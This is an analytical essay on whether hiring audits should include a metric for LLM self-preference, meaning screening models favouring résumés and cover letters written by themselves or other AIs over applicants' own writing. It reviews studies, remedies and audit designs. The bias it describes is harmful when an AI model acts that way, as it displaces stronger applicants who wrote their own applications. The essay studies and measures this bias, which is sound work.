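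Some self-preference remained. Qwen 2.5 72B voted for its own wrong answers on a multiple-choice test 19 points more often than for other models' wrong answers, and larger models tended to show more self-preference than smaller ones. But in the news-summary task from the study by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own inferior summaries around 20 points less often than for other models'. That task is the closest of the four to writing a résumé summary, so the result casts some doubt on the self-recognition theory. However, the researchers relied on GPT-5 to decide which summaries were inferior, and GPT-4's results come from only 163 of them.

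The same control would work for the résumé experiment. Suppose GPT-4o chose its own summaries over the applicants' 91% of the time, and equally good summaries by DeepSeek-V3 over the applicants' 88% of the time. Its self-preference would be 3 percentage points, and the rest of its preference would be for AI writing in general.

### Newer models and fuller applications

The models that Xu and colleagues tested are now old. In a November 2026 study, Pagan and colleagues used newer ones, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For each of ten jobs, eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates. Nine of those models scored the candidates from 1 to 10 based on the CV alone, the letter alone, or both.

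For each evaluator and writer, the researchers calculated a preference gap:

gap = average of (score with this writer's letter − the same candidate's average score across all eleven letters)

When the evaluators saw both the CV and the letter, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the largest gap in favour of its own letters, at 0.22 points. GPT-5-mini gave its own letters 0.19 points more than average, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave its own 0.14 more, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no gap. By comparison, the scores of strong and weaker candidates differed by about 2.25 points when the evaluators saw only the CV.

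Part of each of these small gaps reflects preferences the evaluators share. The nine evaluators together scored DeepSeek V4 Flash's letters 0.10 points above average, so only about 0.12 of its 0.22-point gap is specific to that model judging itself. The same subtraction leaves about 0.07 points for GPT-5-mini and 0.02 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The gaps were much smaller when evaluators saw the CV as well as the letter. With only the letter, the most popular writer had an average gap of 0.45 points across all evaluators. With both, the largest average gap was 0.12. GPT-4o-mini's letters were among the favourites on their own, but scored slightly below average when evaluators could also see the CV. Evaluators in the résumé experiment saw only the summaries, which probably made its gaps larger than they would be in real screening.

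The researchers also tested whether ordinary features of the writing could explain the preferences. Evaluators gave higher scores to letters closer in meaning to the job advertisement and, to a lesser extent, to more readable ones. With the CV present, measurable features explained almost exactly as much of the remaining variation in scores as knowing which model had written the letter. This suggests that the evaluators were mostly responding to qualities any writer could imitate, and that a hidden signature only the model itself would recognise played little part.

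The forced choice probably explains much of why one study found gaps of 82% and the other a fraction of a point. If a model scored its own summary 7.1 and the applicant's 7.0 every time, it would choose its own summary in every pair and the gap would be 100%. Chen and Xiao saw a similar effect with their Sydney résumés, where a gap between ethnic groups disappeared once the models could declare a tie. A slight preference still matters when an employer has to choose between two very similar candidates, but it would seldom put a weak candidate ahead of a strong one.

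The two studies also compare different things, because Pagan and colleagues included no human writing. They think applicants who use no AI face a larger disadvantage than any they measured, which is plausible but untested for these models.

### The simulated shortlists

Xu and colleagues also estimated how self-preference might affect applicants' chances by simulating shortlisting 30 times in each of 24 occupations. Each time, they took five people's résumés and made a pool of ten summaries, five written by the applicants and five by the model doing the screening. The model, which was GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.3 70B, then had to pick four. With no preference, the shortlist would contain two of each kind on average.

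The paper reports that applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, averaged across the three models. The advantage was largest in sales and accounting and smallest in agriculture and the car industry.

"More likely" is probably the wrong description of these figures. The graph behind them shows the AI percentage minus the human percentage, apparently meaning each side's share of the places:

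advantage = AI summaries' share of places − human summaries' share of places

On that reading, an advantage of 23% means that about 62% of the places went to AI summaries and 38% to human ones, so an AI summary was 1.6 times as likely to succeed. An advantage of 60% means a split of 80% to 20%, so an AI summary was four times as likely to succeed. The paper's wording therefore understates the simulated effect.

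But the simulation probably exaggerates what would happen to real applicants. The prompt asked for the best candidates "for the role" without saying what the role was, and the model again saw only summaries. Each person also competed against a copy of themselves with identical qualifications, so there was often little except the writing to distinguish candidates. Real applicants differ in experience, and employers usually tell the software what they are looking for. The screening model also wrote all the AI summaries, so the simulation can't show whether another model's summaries would have done as well.

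Pagan and colleagues tried a more realistic version, although they measured the effect of using different AI writers, not self-preference. They ranked 50 candidates by CV and then added cover letters. Even when everyone used the same writer, random variation and the added letters pushed about two of the top 25 candidates out of the top half. In the worst combination, the top 25 used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that people can run on a laptop, and the bottom 25 used DeepSeek V3.2. This pushed out about 1.8 more of the top 25 than if everyone had used the small model. The researchers see the small model as a stand-in for what applicants use if they can't pay for a better one, but many of those applicants probably use the free version of a commercial chatbot.

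### Do the remedies work?

Xu and colleagues tested two ways of reducing the gap between a model's own summaries and the applicants'. The simpler one told the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé and to "focus only on the quality of the content". The other took a vote among the original model and two small ones, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which had shown little or no self-preference.

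| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gap | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| With the instruction | 61% | 30% | 60% |
| Majority vote with two small models | 30% | 23% | 29% |
| Majority vote with two coin tosses (calculated) | 41% | 39% | 36% |

The instruction worked well for Llama 3.3 70B but cut the gap by only about a quarter for GPT-4o and a sixth for DeepSeek-V3. The business school announced that the strategies reduced the bias "by more than half", which is true of voting but not of the instruction in general.

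Voting looks more impressive, but the last row of the table shows why the result needs a closer look. Suppose GPT-4o chooses its own summary 91% of the time and the other two judges toss coins. If GPT-4o votes for its own summary, that summary wins unless both coins go against it, which happens a quarter of the time. If GPT-4o votes for the applicant's summary, its own wins only if both coins favour it:

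P(own summary wins) = 0.91 × ¾ + 0.09 × ¼ = 0.705

The gap is then 70.5% − 29.5%, or 41%. Two judges who know nothing about résumés would cut the gap in half.

The real panels did better than that, but this might not mean that the small models judged well. GPT-4o's vote affects the result only when the two small models disagree. If they were guessing but agreed 63% of the time instead of 50%, GPT-4o's vote would decide 37% of cases, and its gap would fall to the 30% the researchers found. The small models could easily agree that often if, for instance, both tended to pick whichever summary came first. Because the researchers randomised the order, a model with that habit would also appear to have no self-preference.

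Guessing would make the screening worse for everyone. If a large model picked the better candidate 90% of the time, a majority vote between it and two coin tosses would do so only 70% of the time. Xu and colleagues don't report how either remedy affected accuracy. An employer could check this with pairs of stronger and weaker résumés like the ones Castleman and colleagues used.

Other remedies have drawbacks too. Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results when they asked models to reason before answering, and self-preference increased in some Qwen models. *Breaking the Mirror* explores steering, or adjusting a model's internal activity while it judges, but an employer that rents a commercial model usually can't do that.

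An employer could also choose a screening model whose rankings depend less on who wrote the application. Pagan and colleagues had each of nine evaluators rank the eleven letters for every candidate, then added up how far each writer's average rank was from the middle. A lower total means a more neutral evaluator. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest total, 11.2, when given only the letters, and the lowest, 6.3, when also given the CVs. DeepSeek V3.2's total rose from 10.7 to 14.9 when the CVs were added. An employer who tested models on letters alone could easily pick the wrong one, so it would need to test with the same documents its software reads in practice.

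## Should audits include a self-preference metric?

Xu and colleagues argue that regulators should treat self-preference as a distinct form of algorithmic bias. In their only sentence on auditing, they write that "third-party audits could incorporate self-preference metrics", but they don't say which metric they mean, who would calculate it or what result would count as a failure. They also suggest requiring employers to disclose whether AI screens résumés and what safeguards they have.

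In a more specific proposal from November 2026, Pagan and colleagues call for organisations that assess hiring tools to repeat the team's cover-letter experiment regularly, much as some employers must already repeat demographic audits. This "model-of-origin" audit would measure a screening model's preferences among all AI writers, including itself.

No law, standard or audit firm appears to have adopted either proposal as of late 2026. New York requires comparisons only by sex, race and ethnicity. Pagan and colleagues think the EU AI Act's assessments could provide a legal basis for their audit, but they note that current guidance doesn't mention the problem. Criteria Corp, which sells pre-employment tests, argues in *The AI Hiring Blind Spot* that the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 encourages organisations to look for bias between AI systems. But the company's summary of the standard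 mentions bias monitoring only for protected groups.

### What a demographic audit misses

Suppose half the men and half the women who apply for a job use AI to write their résumés, and the screening tool favours those résumés. This changes who is shortlisted, but if the men and women are equally qualified, their selection rates will stay equal and the impact ratio will be 1. A woman who wrote her own résumé could lose her place to a less qualified woman who used ChatGPT, and New York's audit would not detect this.

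The employer probably wouldn't notice either, because applications don't record which tool wrote them. Pagan and colleagues add that the applicant bears most of the harm, because an interviewer will probably see through a weaker candidate's polished letter but will never meet a stronger candidate whom the software rejects. Their worst combination of AI writers displaced about two of the 25 strongest candidates on average. When GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek V3.2 did the screening, some combinations displaced as many as 3.2.

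Xu and colleagues also worry that, over many rounds of hiring, the style of the most popular models could become standard among applicants. People who write differently would then be at a growing disadvantage.

A practical argument for the metric is that auditors can test for self-preference without applicants' personal data. Pagan and colleagues used public collections of CVs and job advertisements. By contrast, many New York auditors don't know the race or sex of some of the people they are supposed to compare.

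Some of the loudest support comes from companies that sell pre-employment assessments. Prevue HR's *AI Self-Preferencing in Hiring* and the Criteria Corp article both conclude that employers should rely less on résumés and more on these assessments. Prevue HR also repeats the claim that a simple instruction cut the bias by more than half, which was not generally true.

### Objections and replies

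Nobody seems to have published a direct argument against the proposal. However, its supporters concede several problems, and research on measuring self-preference raises another.

Pagan and colleagues acknowledge that users of a particular writing tool are not a legally protected group. Favouring ChatGPT users does not by itself break discrimination law. Xu and colleagues reply that fairness audits should cover more than demographic gaps. A better reply may be that self-preference is a validity problem. The choice of writing tool is very weak evidence of whether someone can do the job, so a score that depends on it is a worse measure of any applicant.

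It is also hard to separate a model's bias towards its own writing from good judgement about which text is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models favoured their own answers more, largely because those answers were objectively better.

Roytburg and colleagues express the distinction as a formula:

net bias = share of pairs in which the model wrongly chooses its own text − share in which it wrongly rejects its own text

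Suppose a model's own summary is better in 60 of 100 pairs, and the model chooses it in 54 of them. The model also chooses its own summary in 20 of the 40 pairs where that summary is worse. In total it chooses its own summary 74 times when it should have done so 60 times, so its net bias is 14 pairs in 100. An auditor who reported only the 74 would make the model look far more biased than it is. The net figure alone would hide 6 of the 20 undeserved choices, because they are offset by the 6 pairs in which the model wrongly rejected its own summary.

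To use this formula, an auditor has to know which text is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes comparing the model's scores with independent "gold" judgements. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) instead compares how a model ranks its own answer to a medical question with how other models rank that answer. Every model in the main test ranked its own answers more favourably than the others did, so better quality can't easily explain the whole effect. But if all the models prefer AI prose to human prose, this comparison will hide the preference that hurts applicants who write their own résumés.

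For a hiring audit, whether the preferred résumé is better written may matter less than it seems. If two résumés contain the same facts, the better-written one doesn't describe a better warehouse worker. Even for a job that involves writing, a résumé polished by ChatGPT is poor evidence of how well the applicant writes. An employer could fairly point out that human recruiters reward polish too. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which algorithmic help with résumés increased hiring. This is a good reason not to blame AI screening alone, but it doesn't make the preference useful to the employer.

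A third objection is that results go out of date when a vendor replaces its model. Pagan and colleagues expect their own rankings to change, and their data show how large the change could be. When screening models saw only the cover letters, they scored GPT-4o-mini's letters 0.44 points above average and letters by GPT-5-mini, a later OpenAI model, 0.12 points below. Pagan and colleagues reply that the method will last even if the results don't. An audit could state the exact model version and date, and the employer could repeat the test after every update. Demographic results can also change with an update, so this objection applies to New York's audits too.

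Finally, auditors rarely know which model, if any, applicants used to write their applications. Prevue HR concludes that an ordinary audit "has nothing to measure". Auditors can avoid this problem by creating the test applications themselves, as both research teams did. They may also not know which model the vendor's tool runs on, but they can include writing from all the likely ones. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that models favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own answers, so an auditor who guessed the right developer but the wrong version might still detect the effect.

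Auditors can use test applications to measure how much the choice of writing tool affects a screening system's results, but they need data on real applicants to find out how many people this affects and whether those people mostly belong to particular groups.

### Could self-preference cause adverse impact?

If one protected group uses AI writing tools less than another, a tool that favours AI-written résumés will lower that group's selection rate. An impact ratio calculated from real applicants includes this effect but can't show its cause, so Prevue HR is only partly right that a four-fifths audit can't catch it. A correspondence test would miss the effect because the two résumés differ only in the name.

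The best available evidence on job seekers is an early 2026 survey by the job site ZipRecruiter, reported in *AI-Powered Job Seekers Are Twice as Likely to Land an Offer*. It found that 42% of women and 34% of men avoided AI altogether in their job search. Education made a bigger difference, with 92% of people with graduate degrees using AI compared with 60% of high-school graduates. Women with graduate degrees were still less likely than men with graduate degrees to use it frequently (65% versus 80%).

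ZipRecruiter found that 76% of frequent AI users had received at least one job offer, compared with 33% of people who avoided AI. It cautions that frequent users may have more resources, connections and confidence. The figures therefore don't show that AI helped anyone get a job, let alone that self-preference did.

Suppose 1,000 equally qualified men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply for a job, and 660 of the men and 580 of the women use AI, as in the survey. The tool shortlists 40% of AI-written résumés and 10% of the others. It will choose 298 men (264 + 34) and 274 women (232 + 42), so the impact ratio for women is 0.92. In general:

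impact ratio = [1 + (k − 1) × b] ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × a]

Here a is the share of applicants who use AI in the group that uses it more, b is the share in the other group, and k is how many times as likely an AI-written résumé is to succeed as a human-written one. Simulations by Xu and colleagues imply that k is between about 1.6 and 4, which probably exaggerates the advantage. The ratio can't fall below b ÷ a, however strong the preference.

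| Groups compared | Share using AI | Ratio if k = 1.6 | Ratio if k = 4 | Lowest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men, in their job search | 58%, 66% | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Women and men aged 25–34, frequent personal use | 26%, 38% | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| People aged 50 and over and people under 50, any use of ChatGPT | 28%, 57% | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| High-school graduates and people with graduate degrees, in their job search | 60%, 92% | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

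The figures for people aged 25–34 come from *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026). Those for ChatGPT come from *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

On the job-search figures, self-preference alone couldn't push women's ratio below 0.8, but it could make a tool with another bias fail the four-fifths rule. If women's ratio would otherwise be 0.85, multiplying it by 0.92 for self-preference gives 0.78.

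Age is the greater concern, and New York's audits don't cover it. But the ChatGPT figures probably overstate the age gap in AI use among applicants, because many people over 50 have retired, and those looking for work may use AI more than other people their age. Education isn't a protected trait, but a tool that penalizes applicants with less schooling could also disadvantage a racial group, as Duke Power's high-school requirement did.

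The gaps look smaller in other surveys. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 29% of men and 32% of women said they hadn't used AI at work in the past week. 34% of workers under 50 and 29% of older workers used it for writing tasks. These figures seem to cover only people who use AI at work, which would leave out those at the greatest disadvantage. They also imply that about 30% of men and 18% of women used AI every day, so men and women may differ more in how often they use it than in whether they use it.

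None of these surveys shows which chatbot the applicants used for their résumés. This matters because a screening tool that runs on Claude and favours only Claude's writing would benefit far fewer people than one that favours all AI prose. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of US adults used ChatGPT and about a quarter used Gemini, but no more than about one in ten used Claude.

It is uncertain how a court would treat any of this. A self-preference test could help an applicant identify the practice that caused a gap, and for most jobs the employer would struggle to show that a preference for AI-written text was job-related. A screening model that worked equally well without the preference could be the less discriminatory alternative.

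### A test an auditor could run

An auditor could start with about 1,000 real résumés for the kind of job the employer is filling. Ideally, they would predate the widespread use of AI writing tools, because if the "human" résumés already contain AI prose, the test will understate the advantage of using AI. *The Resume Report 2026* (Kurtuy, 2026), based on a survey of 2,000 US adults for a résumé-building company, found that 42.6% had used AI the last time they updated their résumé.

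Several models then rewrite each résumé, with instructions to keep every fact. They should include the model behind the screening tool, if the vendor will name it, and models from other developers. Using several also reduces the effect of any one model's quirks. When Castleman and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to choose between candidates who differed by two qualifications, it chose the more qualified one in 90% of pairs when Gemini had written the résumés, but only 74% when Claude had.

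Auditors need to check the rewrites, because a model may add a skill the applicant doesn't have. Chen and Xiao used software to reject any version that dropped a required fact or added an unsupported skill, and 505 of their 510 versions passed. Their résumés came from structured profiles, so the facts were easy to check. With real résumés, a person should also read a sample.

The auditor submits every version separately through the employer's actual system, with its usual prompt, job description and cut-off. As controls, the auditor also submits the original again to measure how often decisions change at random, and a version improved by a human editor to measure how much ordinary editing helps.

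These invented results are for 1,000 résumés:

| Version | Newly shortlisted | Newly rejected | Change in shortlisting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, submitted again | 30 | 30 | 0.0 points |
| Edited by a person | 42 | 30 | +1.2 points |
| Rewritten by another developer's model | 58 | 28 | +3.0 points |
| Rewritten by the screening model | 66 | 26 | +4.0 points |

Using the employer's own model raises an applicant's chances by 4 percentage points. McNemar's test gives a z of about 4.1, so the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. But ordinary polish accounts for 1.2 of those points and a preference for AI prose for another 1.8. Only the remaining 1 point might be self-preference, and it could instead reflect better writing by the screening model. The auditor could check by having several other models judge the same two rewrites.

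That last point is also hard to measure. If the two AI versions led to different decisions for 7% of résumés, the auditor would need about 5,500 résumés for an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference. An auditor with a normal budget could therefore establish whether using AI helps applicants, but often not whether using the same AI that screens the résumés helps them more.

The auditor should also report the change for each demographic group, because rewriting may help some people more than others, such as those writing in a second language. This requires either invented names or résumés from people who have stated their race and sex, and the second option brings back the need for personal data. Small groups are again a problem. If rewriting got seven of 100 applicants shortlisted and three rejected, z would be only about 0.9.

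### Testing every kind of rewording

A broader alternative is to test whether any change in presentation alters the result when the qualifications stay the same. Chen and Xiao's experiment suggests that an auditor who looked only for self-preference would miss a lot. For one of their models, Qwen2.5-7B, they report how often each kind of change altered which of two candidates scored higher:

| Change to both résumés | Comparisons that changed |
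|---|---|
| Jumbled layout, as from a badly read file | 47% |
| AI polish | 40% |
| Paragraphs instead of bullet points | 38% |
| Extra, redundant wording | 25% |

AI polish affected the model's choices, but less than a badly read file did. The model was small and not very good at picking the stronger candidate, so AI polish may have the larger effect in better models.

An auditor can run the broader test without knowing which model the vendor uses or why a model scores one text above another. The test also covers applicants who have never used AI but chose an unusual template.

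However, the share of decisions that change doesn't measure who benefits. A tool that changed its decisions at random would do badly on this test without favouring AI users. Chen and Xiao also applied each change to both résumés in a pair, so they didn't test what happens when only one applicant uses AI. An auditor would need to rewrite one résumé at a time and record whether its score rises or falls.

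Stability isn't enough either. Two simple keyword-matching programs changed only 4% and 5% of their decisions in the same experiment, but they gave the stronger candidate the higher score less than half the time.

### What a new metric should have to show

Every additional metric costs money and gives readers another number that they could misread, so legislators could reasonably set conditions before requiring one. They might ask for evidence of harm in systems that employers actually use, a measurement that other auditors can repeat, data that auditors can get, and a remedy for a bad result.

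Self-preference doesn't yet meet the first condition. The evidence comes from researchers who prompted language models directly, without using any real employer's software. By contrast, the pymetrics study, which Stanford HAI calls the first large-scale study of hiring algorithms "in the wild", found adverse impact among real applications. Outsiders can't easily test an employer's system without the employer's help, so the lack of evidence from real systems shouldn't count entirely against self-preference, but it is a good reason to begin with voluntary tests.

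Auditors can repeat each other's measurements of self-preference only if they use the same method, because forced choices make the preference look much larger than separate scores do. With a fixed method, the results can be fairly steady. When Pagan and colleagues had each model score the same application four times, the scores typically varied by half a point or less. That variation is still larger than any model's preference for its own letters, so an auditor would have to average over hundreds of applications.

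The data for the test itself are easy to get, but the data for estimating how many real applicants the bias affects are not. Employers could ask applicants which tools they used, but some would probably lie if they thought the answer might count against them.

An employer could switch models, tell the model to ignore who wrote the text, or improve the scoring criteria, but none of these remedies is well proven. Better criteria may not help much. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, self-preference was no weaker when the researchers removed the criteria altogether, and they conclude that changing the criteria is unlikely to control it. Pagan and colleagues are more optimistic because ordinary writing features account for most of the preferences they found, and an employer could monitor those features without knowing how the model works internally.

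On this evidence, it is too early for a law to require a separate self-preference score. An auditor who already tests whether rewording a résumé changes the result can include versions written by several AI models at little extra cost, and report how much each model's version helps the applicant. This would measure the whole advantage of using AI. To an applicant who wrote her own résumé, that matters more than how much of the advantage comes from self-preference.
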